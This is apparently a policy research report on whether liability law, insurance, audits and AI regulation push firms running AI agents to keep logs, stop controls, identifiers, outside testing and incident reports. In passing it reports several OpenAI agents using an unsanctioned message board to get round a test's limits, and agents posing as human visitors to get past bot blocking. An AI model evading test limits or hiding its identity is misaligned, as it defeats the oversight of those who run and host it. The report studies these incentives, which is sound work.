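These rules discourage a firm from destroying evidence once a dispute is likely, but they generally don't require it to create any. If the shop's traces expire after 14 days and the courier first complains after a month, the shop has probably broken no rule. A short deletion schedule is therefore a lawful way to hold less evidence. It also saves storage, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a firm chose it for legal reasons.

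### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, gives manufacturers a stronger reason to produce their records. It replaces rules from 1985 and treats software as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. A software manufacturer is also responsible for faulty updates, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety, while the software remains under its control. Open-source software is exempt only if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

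A company that develops an agent, even for its own use, or sells one under its own name counts as a manufacturer. So does a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. A shop that only runs an agent it bought would normally not count. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, gives the similar example of a tax adviser who uses ChatGPT to draft letters to clients.

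Suppose an agent that organises a family's computer files deletes ten years of photographs, and a parent sues the developer:

1. The parent presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a message showing that the agent was working in that folder.
2. The court orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence that it has, such as the trace, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form.
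3. If the developer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The parent must still prove the loss. The court also presumes that a defect caused the loss if it is the kind of loss such a defect typically causes.
4. The developer can rebut these presumptions, for example with a log showing that another program deleted the photographs.

The duty to disclose covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A developer that refuses to hand over a trace it has will face the presumption, but it is less clear what happens if the trace expired months earlier. The parent would then have to rely on a separate rule, under which the court must presume a defect, or its causal link to the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the parent shows that the defect or link is likely. A developer without the trace would lack its best means of rebutting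 that presumption.

| What the firm did with its log | Likely result in a US federal court | Likely result under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to disclose it | Orders and penalties | The court presumes a defect |
| Deleted it to defeat a claim | The court may presume that it was unfavourable | National rules on destroyed evidence, and possibly a presumption of defect |
| Deleted it on schedule, or never made one | Usually no penalty | No log to disclose, but the court may presume a defect if proof is too difficult |

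Proof of care helps a manufacturer less under the directive than in a negligence case. The developer can't escape liability by showing that it tested the agent thoroughly, and its liability isn't reduced because a stranger's planted instructions also contributed to the damage. Its log is useful if it shows that the agent worked safely, that something else caused the loss, or that the user was partly to blame.

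A manufacturer also gains no defence by not looking for problems. It can avoid liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered, but the test is the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, not what the company knew. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) notes that Finland's draft law omits even this defence.

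The time limits on claims also favour keeping records for a long time. An injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and the outer limit is generally ten years. A trace that expires after 14 days will be gone long before most claims are filed.

### Harms that the directive leaves out

The directive covers injury to people, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for work at all. It doesn't cover the courier's docked pay unless the lost pay results from one of those harms. PocketOS couldn't have claimed for its deleted reservation database either, because only natural persons can claim and the data was for professional use. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned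 in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the resulting losses. The directive doesn't cover money lost in this way.

People with these losses can still sue under national contract or negligence law, but they may not get the same help with evidence there. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were split in October 2026 over whether to bring back separate AI liability rules.

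### How many countries have adopted it?

The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, but each member state must first write them into its own law. At least four of the 27 had adopted laws by early December. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an August review by the law firm Reed Smith, lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having adopted theirs. Januschewsky reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8 and the government published it on October 27.

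In August another eleven states had draft laws, seven had taken only early steps, and five had made no known public progress. More than four states may have adopted laws by now, since Slovakia and the Netherlands aimed to finish in the autumn. Austria still had no government bill in parliament on December 4. Where a country is late, a claimant generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, so the older national rules will continue to matter.

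National laws also differ in how much they help claimants get evidence. Freeman and colleagues report that Denmark's draft law lets courts order a company to create a new document by compiling information it already has. Finland's approach limits such orders to existing evidence and rules out fines for non-compliance. A Danish court could therefore require a readable account of what an agent did, while a Finnish court might have to work from the raw trace.

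Reed Smith advises companies to review how long they keep documents and how quickly they could collect and explain them. That review could lead a company to keep better records of its agent's actions but write down less about its own concerns. Reed Smith notes that in many member states, a company can't withhold its in-house lawyers' communications as privileged.

### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* began when a passenger asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days, which contradicted the airline's policy. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply.

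The passenger had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, so the airline couldn't have avoided the claim by deleting its log. A firm that is liable for what its chatbot says has good reason to keep its own copy of each conversation, in case the customer's is incomplete or altered. But the award was too small to justify much spending, since a hundred such claims a year would cost about C$81,000. The courier would have no screenshot, having never taken part in the refund conversation.

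### OpenAI's chat logs

Records became a burden for OpenAI after The New York Times sued it for copyright infringement. In May 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy commitments. The general duty to preserve new logs ended on September 26, 2025, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved. The court later ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

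The preservation order didn't affect business customers with "zero data retention" agreements, because OpenAI stored none of their content. A firm following the case could reasonably conclude that keeping no logs is safest, since routine deletion offers little protection once a lawsuit has begun and a court can suspend it.

This is a stronger argument against storing millions of conversations than against keeping records of consequential actions. The newspaper needed a large sample of conversations to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles, but the courier would need only the record of one refund run. If the shop kept that record separately from its customers' conversations, it could hand the record over without exposing anyone else's messages.

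### The Benavides verdict against Tesla

In April 2019, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through a Florida intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

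Tesla said it didn't have key data from a fatal crash. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, report that a hacker working for the claimants found the data on a chip from the car, and that Tesla later told the court it did have the data. Their article, as quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025), adds that the data was marked for deletion on the car's computer. The chip also held confirmation that Tesla had received the crash recording within moments.

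It is hard to know how much the missing data affected the verdict. Tesla argued afterwards that allegations about its handling of data had improperly influenced the jury, according to the Expert Institute. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the verdict, Fortune (2025) reports, and the dispute ended up costing it far more. But it may have misjudged the jury for reasons unrelated to the missing data.

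The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to overturn it, or else to cut the punitive damages to three times the $42.6 million compensation, or about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) describes a brief by business groups that also opposes making carmakers liable for leaving out safety features that aren't standard in the industry. If courts applied that view to AI agents, a developer could defend a 14-day log by showing that its competitors did no better.

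The case gives a firm good reason to find and disclose data that it already has. It gives less reason to record more, because a firm might decide that creating the data was its mistake. The claimants also had the car, which held a copy of the data. An agent's trace may exist only on computers that the shop or its suppliers control, so if they delete it, the courier has no copy to examine.

### Will insurers ask for better logs?

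Many businesses rely on general liability insurance to pay for injuries and damage they cause to others. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI drafted by Verisk, which writes policy wording for the industry. The broader version removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation, while a narrower one removes cover only for defamation and similar wrongs. The exclusions are optional, so two firms running the same agent may have different cover.

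An insurance exclusion leaves the firm to pay for its own losses, which gives it more reason to prevent them if it has enough money to pay. If it doesn't have enough, the judgment-proof problem returns and the victim may receive nothing.

Some insurers now sell separate insurance for AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) links insurance for agents to its own standard, AIUC-1, which covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and effects on society. The standard includes logging and outside testing of the agent. The logs help the insurer price the risk and, after an incident, decide whether a claim is valid.

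But an insurer has to pay only for losses that its customer is legally responsible for and that the policy covers. In the earlier example, each failure caused $8,000 of harm to outsiders, and the firm paid a tenth of that. An insurer that took over this liability would expect to pay $800 per failure, so it would have no financial reason to demand a control that costs more than $800 per failure prevented. Insurance can make a firm take its existing liability more seriously, but it doesn't give the insurer a financial reason to prevent harm to a courier who will never sue.

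The size of the premium matters too. If the shop pays $40,000 a year for insurance and a reliable audit record costs $15,000, a 10% discount saves only $4,000. The incentive would be stronger if an insurer refused to cover the shop without the record, or if a bank refused to sign a $300,000 contract with an agent company that didn't keep one.

### What customers' auditors check

Business customers often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines the supplier's controls. The report always covers security, and the supplier can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers how the controls are designed on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over several months. Customers may also ask for certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI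 systems.

| Form of assurance | What the auditor mainly checks | What a safety overseer would still want to know |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Whether controls over the supplier's systems and data work | Whether the agent harmed anyone while those controls were working |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the organisation has a process for managing AI risks and follows it | Whether a particular agent's logs are complete and its entries true |
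| AIUC-1 | Whether an agent has the required safeguards and how it performs in tests | Whether the tests would find harm that the customer never notices |

A SOC 2 auditor reviewing the refund agent might confirm that only three engineers can delete log entries and that a manager approved each person's access. The auditor would have no reason to ask the delivery company whether the coffee machine was damaged in transit. The supplier could pass the audit even if the agent had blamed the wrong company hundreds of times.

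ISO/IEC 42001 comes closer to addressing the courier's problem. Its controls include assessing how an AI system affects individuals and society, keeping event logs while the system is in use, and giving people a way to report harm. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies doing so, and the certificate covers only the activities the organisation chose to include. A safety overseer would therefore want to read the certificate's scope and the list of omitted controls, then test the reporting channel with a complaint from someone who isn't a customer.

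A certificate doesn't show that an insurer or customer changed a firm's behaviour, because the firm may have kept the same logs before it applied. Datadog's encrypted collector is better evidence that buyers can change a product, but it doesn't show that they can make a firm record more. Contracts can also reduce logging, as zero data retention agreements do. A better test would be a difference-in-differences study of firms' log settings before and after they negotiated an insurance policy or contract.

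## Which oversight features do firms leave out, and do current laws require them?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, from price to safety test results. The researchers relied on what developers had made public by December 31, 2025, and gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes.

The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Of these, 135 were among the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, so 56% of that category was blank, compared with about 8% of the other entries.

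| Feature | Agents with public documentation, out of 30 | Who gains most from it |
|---|---|---|
| Security or compliance standard | About 25 | The firm, through sales to businesses |
| Pause or stop control | 20 | The firm and the user |
| Programme for reporting security flaws | 18 | The firm and its customers |
| Detailed trace that the user can see | 10, and 6 more with a summary | The firm and the user |
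| Sandbox | 9 | The firm, and outsiders for some harms |
| Default rule on disclosing that it is AI | At most 9 | People who deal with the agent |
| Stable identifying details for web traffic | 7 | Websites the agent visits |
| Results of internal safety tests | At most 5 | Outsiders and cautious customers |
| Third-party testing | 3 | Outsiders and cautious customers |
| Signed web requests | 1 | Websites the agent visits |

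Most of the list fits the idea that firms provide the features that help them run and sell their agents. A website that an agent visits, for example, usually pays the developer nothing, so the developer has little commercial reason to build features for it.

Developers have more reason to invite outsiders to look for security flaws than to invite them to test for safety. A security flaw threatens the developer and its customers, whereas an outside safety test can produce an embarrassing finding about harm that the developer doesn't bear.

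Sandboxes fit less well. They protect the firm's own systems, yet only nine agents had a documented one. Some business agents may have little need for one. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, acts mainly on a company's internal records, which limits the damage it can do elsewhere.

The documented stop controls on some business platforms only let a customer stop all of its agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Four products that work without supervision had no documented stop control.

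### Does undocumented mean absent?

In the Index, "none found" means the researchers found no public information about a feature, while "none" means they confirmed it was missing. For outside testing, three agents had documented tests and 23 were marked "none found", so the true number of tested agents could be anywhere from 3 to 26. If it were 26, outside testing would be more common than documented stop controls.

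The problem is smaller for features that work only if outsiders know about them. A website can't check an agent's signature unless the developer has published the means to do so. But an unpublished safety test may have led the developer to fix something, even though nobody outside the firm can rely on the result.

About 23% of the companies responded to the researchers, and only four sent substantive comments. A company has some reason to correct an entry that makes its product look worse than it is, so the lack of corrections is weak evidence that some features really were missing, though it may also mean that nobody dealt with the email.

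The Index leaves out agents built for a single task and agents that firms use only internally, so it wouldn't cover the shop's refund agent. It includes platforms on which a shop could build one, such as Salesforce's Agentforce. For these platforms, the Index describes the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up, but a shop might use far fewer of the available controls.

The counts are also nearly a year old. The team invites corrections on the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page but lists none there. Comparing the 2024 and 2025 editions can't show a trend, because the team changed how it chose agents and left only nine fields unchanged.

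### Which agents do the new laws cover?

Most binding AI rules apply either to particular sensitive uses or to developers of the largest models, so an ordinary business agent can fall outside them.

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the sensitive uses that count as high-risk. The duties also apply to AI in some products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses and August 2, 2028 for the products. The EU's reasons included delays in writing the technical standards that firms would follow.

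An agent that handles refunds for a shop isn't on the high-risk list. But a system that a delivery company uses to evaluate its couriers could be, because the employment category includes monitoring and evaluating workers. If the shop's agent falsely recorded an item as "damaged in delivery", the delivery company's system could dock the courier's pay, and only that system could be subject to the high-risk rules. Its log might show only that the shop had reported damage. The evidence that the report was baseless would be in the shop's records, which the shop would be free to delete.

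California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also focuses on large developers. A shop that runs an agent on one of these models has no duties under either law.

| Rules | Who they apply to | Relevant content | Start date | Do they cover the refund agent? |
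|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers and deployers | Logs, human oversight, incident reports | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act, dealings with people | Developers | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | August 2, 2026 | Yes, if the shop uses it in the EU |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Developers | Model testing, incident reports | August 2, 2025 | Only the model underneath |
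| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Published safety framework, incident reports | January 1, 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Published safety framework, incident reports | January 1, 2027 | No |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Organisations that deploy agents | Advice on limits, approvals, testing and monitoring | January 2026 | Yes, but it is voluntary |

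Singapore's framework is the closest of these to a guide for ordinary business agents. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative in early 2026 on standards for agents, including ways to identify them, but these are also voluntary. China requires online services to label AI-generated content. The labels help readers recognise the content but don't show what an agent has done. The United Kingdom has no general AI law and relies on existing regulators and on voluntary cooperation from the largest developers.

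Some rules on other subjects do apply to ordinary agents. For example, California's upcoming 15-minute limit for connecting a customer to a person will help the customer who wants a refund, but not the courier, who isn't a customer.

### What the EU adds to logs and stop controls

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems require some features that many firms already have. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works.

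Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the Act's requirement that developers keep the logs they control for at least six months. Blue Note Logic quotes the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly those on personal data, can change the period.

Six months is much longer than the 14 days LangSmith keeps traces by default, and slightly longer than the 180-day maximum on its hosted service. A deployer that relied on that service for its legal records would therefore have to export them. The rule would have helped a courier who complained after a month, but not someone who discovered the harm a year later.

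The Act doesn't require the tamper-evident storage that an investigator might want. The duty to keep logs also covers only those the firm controls, so it doesn't give a deployer access to reasoning that the model's developer keeps encrypted.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate, the overseer must be able to ignore or reverse the system's output and halt the system with a stop button or similar control. The article also includes a warning about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. This warning is relevant to the tired employee who approves every request, but it won't make the employee more alert by itself.

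According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor its operation. It must also inform workers before using the system in their workplace, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. These duties start on the same dates as the logging rules, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

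A firm with good logs and a working stop control could meet some of these requirements at little extra cost. It would spend more on training overseers, keeping logs longer and telling outsiders what it does, which it had less reason of its own to do.

If a high-risk system is already in use when the Act's rules start to apply, the rules cover it only after a significant change in its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change. A private firm could therefore keep using an old system without meeting the new logging rules, although most agents will probably change before long.

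Because of the postponement, researchers have until December 2027 to record what firms in the covered sectors already log. That record would be a baseline for judging the Act's effect, though some firms will already be preparing to comply.

### Agent identifiers

A website can try to recognise an agent by its internet address or by its User-Agent string, a short text in which a program names itself. The string is easy to fake. A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake because the developer creates it with a private key that nobody else has. The website checks the signature with a public key that the developer publishes. If the signature is valid, the request came from someone holding the private key and nobody altered the signed parts.

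ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the Index that signed its requests. Seven agents published stable User-Agent strings and IP addresses. Six agents used Chrome-like User-Agent strings and home or local IP addresses, which made them look like human visitors. Browser Use advertised its agent's ability to get past systems that block bots.

A developer may lose business by identifying its agent. Suppose websites admit 60% of agents that identify themselves, and detect and block 20% of those that pose as people. An identified agent can then use 60% of the sites, and a disguised one can use 80%. If websites blocked half of the disguised agents, identified agents would have access to more sites than disguised ones. Identification increases an agent's access only when websites are more likely to admit an identified agent than to miss a disguised one.

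That may help explain why OpenAI signs requests voluntarily. A signature lets a website admit ChatGPT Agent without admitting every program that claims to be it. Large developers that websites want to deal with gain most from signing. An unknown start-up that signs its requests may only make its agent easier to block.

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity concerns the same problem. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, did not identify itself as an agent. Amazon filed a lawsuit in 2025. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching something for a user works "just like a human assistant". The argument has some force, since shops don't usually ask human assistants whom they work for. But an agent, unlike a person, can send thousands of requests a minute, and a shop may need to tell agents apart to find the one causing trouble.

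A valid signature still doesn't name the user, whose account only OpenAI can look up.

For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented default for telling people that they are dealing with AI. Platforms for business agents generally left this disclosure to their customers. Since August 2, 2026, the EU has required developers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that the Digital Omnibus did not postpone this duty.

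The shop's customer should therefore learn that an AI is handling the refund, but the courier, who never talks to the agent, would not. Neither this rule nor any of the binding rules in the table above requires an ordinary business agent to identify itself to websites or to carry a number that links its actions to a responsible person.

### Outside testing and access to evidence

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has tested several of Anthropic's. For a short test of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days of access to the model and could see its reasoning (METR, 2026). Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR took no payment. It drafted the summary and approved the final text, and Anthropic could review and edit the draft.

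METR then received much deeper access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment for this either, though Anthropic provided its models for free.

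METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it did so to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

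METR could share its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and explain which findings depended on the redacted evidence. That is better than a report that doesn't disclose its omissions. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an expert who saw it might reach a different conclusion.

The access still revealed information missing from Anthropic's public report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that report, both from August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

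In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR (2026) had also publicly disagreed with Anthropic in May, when it judged that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

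In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it invites evaluators because it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, since some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

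This access went well beyond what the laws described here required, so it is an example of voluntary oversight. It is weaker evidence of what a company would do without political pressure, because governments were already discussing tougher rules, and a company that grants access early may hope to influence them. The company can also withdraw the access or redact more next time.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report on November 27. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work." Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 and arguing that commercial sensitivity could justify not publishing the evidence but not withholding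 it from the committee.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions deserves some weight, even from people who distrust companies. If faster AI development is dangerous, publishing a method for speeding it up could harm everyone. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't tell how much the redacted material would have helped those competitors. A confidential reader with no stake in the company could check, so Byrne's second request is harder to refuse than the first.

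In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Companies rarely share detailed safety information privately with competitors, for social and legal reasons, so they learn about one another's methods mostly from public documents. Publication also lets other scientists judge the evaluator's work. Without it, a company could choose a friendly evaluator and few people would notice. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable.

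SB 53 and the AI Act mostly don't require outside assessment. Under SB 53, large developers don't have to hire third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but they must describe how they use them and report how far third parties took part in assessing a new model. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. A code of practice that developers can sign to help show compliance goes further by calling for independent evaluators in many cases. For most high-risk uses, the Act lets developers assess their own compliance.

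The EU has stronger powers to obtain evidence than an evaluator invited by a company. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office, which supervises certain AI companies for the EU, can order those companies to provide information or submit to an inspection. A company that refuses can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day of delay. These powers don't give the courier or the public access to the evidence.

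The UK government's AI Security Institute continues to test the most capable models before release, according to *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), a parliamentary question and answer. Developers take part voluntarily. In September, a notice from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), included the question of whether such tests should be legally mandatory.

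### Incident reporting

Eleven days before PocketOS lost its database, another Railway customer described losing data through the same gap in Railway's deletion controls. If Railway had warned every customer about that loss, PocketOS might have moved its backups in time. Such a warning mainly benefits other firms, while the firm that issues it risks bad publicity and compensation claims.

Companies sometimes publish accounts of their failures. OpenAI wrote about the July break-in at Hugging Face, and METR published an investigation. But Hugging Face already knew about the break-in, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping it secret. Railway also explained its deletion controls after a customer's complaint spread online. These cases therefore provide little evidence of how often firms report harm that nobody outside has noticed.

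After the break-in, the chair of the House of Commons science committee wrote to the UK's AI minister. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), described how several OpenAI agents had used an unsanctioned message board to get around the limits of a test. She asked which reporting requirements applied and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to tell California's emergency services office about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must notify a suitable authority within 24 hours. RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Both laws define incidents narrowly. In California, for example, a loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count, but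 only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Lawyers may have to decide whether the Hugging Face break-in met that definition. The PocketOS deletion clearly didn't, because nobody was injured and the agent was not deceiving its developer to escape control, and the courier's lost pay didn't meet it either.

The EU's rules for high-risk systems cover a wider range of harm. A serious incident can be a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A deployer that identifies one must immediately tell the system's developer, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. This duty also starts in December 2027, with the other high-risk rules. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have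 to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

An ordinary agent can still trigger older reporting laws. If the shop's agent emails customers' names and addresses to a stranger, European privacy law generally gives the shop 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The shop has no similar duty when its agent writes something false about a delivery company, even if that could reduce the courier's pay.

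Even under a broad reporting law, firms can report only the incidents they detect. A deployer that reviews only failed runs could honestly report no incidents even if its agent had harmed people in runs that appeared to succeed.

### Monitoring for harm that leaves the work intact

To find that kind of harm, a firm has to check something other than whether the agent finished its task. Many agent products offer little help with this. In the Index, 12 of the 30 agents had no usage monitoring or only told users when they reached a limit.

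One developer, OpenAI, pays for such checks itself by monitoring its Astra model for misalignment. It serves many customers with one model, so a problem it finds in one place may exist in thousands of others. A scandal could also cost it far more than the monitoring. Neither reason applies strongly to the shop.

The AI Act comes closest to requiring this kind of monitoring, but only for high-risk systems. Developers must collect information on how their systems perform after sale, and deployers must monitor for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights on the basis of the developer's instructions. If those instructions explain how to measure errors but not how to notice harm to third parties, a deployer could follow them carefully and miss the courier's case.

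SB 53 and RAISE address catastrophic risks, so they don't require a shop or its software supplier to look for false entries in order records. Singapore's framework covers business agents of this kind and recommends that organisations test them before use and keep monitoring them afterwards, but it isn't legally binding.

The shop could find the problem without an elaborate monitoring system by giving the agent 100 invented refund requests in a test copy of its order system, each for a machine that was faulty before it left the warehouse. If the agent wrongly blamed the delivery company 2% of the time, the test would have an 87% chance of catching it at least once (1 – 0.98¹⁰⁰). The shop gains little from the result, but the delivery company might gain a lot if false damage claims cost it money. It could make the test a condition of its contract with the shop, which an individual courier could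 hardly do.

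## What happened when other industries were required to record and monitor?

The European Union's logging rules for high-risk AI systems don't start until December 2027, so nobody can yet measure what they change. The closest evidence comes from older rules for cars, trucks and government computers. In all three cases, US authorities wanted better records from organisations that often kept some already.

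### Crash recorders in cars

An event data recorder saves a few seconds of data, such as speed and braking, when a car crashes. It often shares hardware with the airbag system, which makes it cheap to add, and carmakers can use the data to improve their designs. PropertyCasualty360's *Warning EDR on Board* (2006) reports that about 64% of 2005 passenger vehicles had a recorder, before any federal standard for recorders applied.

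In August 2006 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, issued a standard for event data recorders but did not require carmakers to install them. From September 2012, any recorder in a new light vehicle had to capture 15 kinds of data in a common format, and the data had to survive crash tests. The recorder had to log speed, throttle and braking twice a second for the five seconds before a crash. Carmakers also had to tell owners about the recorder in the manual and make sure investigators could buy a tool to download the data.

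In December 2012 NHTSA proposed making event data recorders compulsory. It expected manufacturers to keep leaving them out of the 8% of vehicles that still lacked them unless a rule required them. That forecast was wrong, and NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Event Data Recorders* (2019) withdrew the proposal because nearly every new car had a recorder.

| Vehicles | Share with a recorder | Federal rule at the time |
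|---|---|---|
| 2005 | About 64% | None |
| Model year 2010 | About 92% | Standard issued but not yet in force |
| Model year 2017 | 99.6% | Standard in force, mandate proposed |
| Model year 2021 | 99.5% | Standard in force, mandate withdrawn |

The first two rows count any recorder, while the last two count only those that met the standard. Some carmakers may have added recorders between 2012 and 2017 because they expected a mandate, but most had them before NHTSA proposed one and kept them after the threat of a mandate had gone. This is good evidence that a firm will install a cheap recorder without being ordered to, but weaker evidence about what the recorder would have captured without a standard.

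The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected to the withdrawal. Its director argued that investigators need uniform crash data more with each new generation of safety technology, according to Insurance Journal's *Safety Agency Pulls Obama Proposal to Require Event Data Recorders* (2019).

### Were five seconds enough?

In 2015, Congress told NHTSA to find out how many seconds of data car crash recorders should capture. Researchers at Virginia Tech found that five-second recordings missed the start of the driver's evasive steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of crashes where the car left the road. Twenty seconds would cover the driver's actions in about 90% of the cases they studied. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) therefore requires 20 seconds of data at ten readings a second, which raises the number of readings for each measurement from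 about 10 to about 200.

Some carmakers had voluntarily gone beyond the minimum. General Motors had extended its latest recorders to eight seconds, and others took five or ten readings a second. The recorder in one 2007 Ford could store more than 20 seconds, but it had no backup power and didn't meet the crash-survival requirements. Ford later replaced it with one that met the standard, which made the recording more likely to survive a crash but shortened it to five seconds.

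Carmakers provided recorders voluntarily and improved some aspects of their quality without a mandate, but unevenly. The standard gave investigators a common format and a way to read the data. The Ford example also suggests that firms may drop a useful feature if the standard doesn't require it.

The longer recording costs little compared with the price of a car, even by the industry's higher estimate. NHTSA estimates $0.87 per vehicle for a software change and up to $2.20 if the carmaker also needs new hardware. The carmakers' trade association estimated $5.40 per vehicle, plus $8.4 million per manufacturer for development and testing. But General Motors said that eight seconds was more than enough to understand a crash, and much of the benefit of a longer recording goes to investigators and to people who will drive safer cars later. A firm that gains almost nothing from an improvement can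 leave it out even when it is very cheap.

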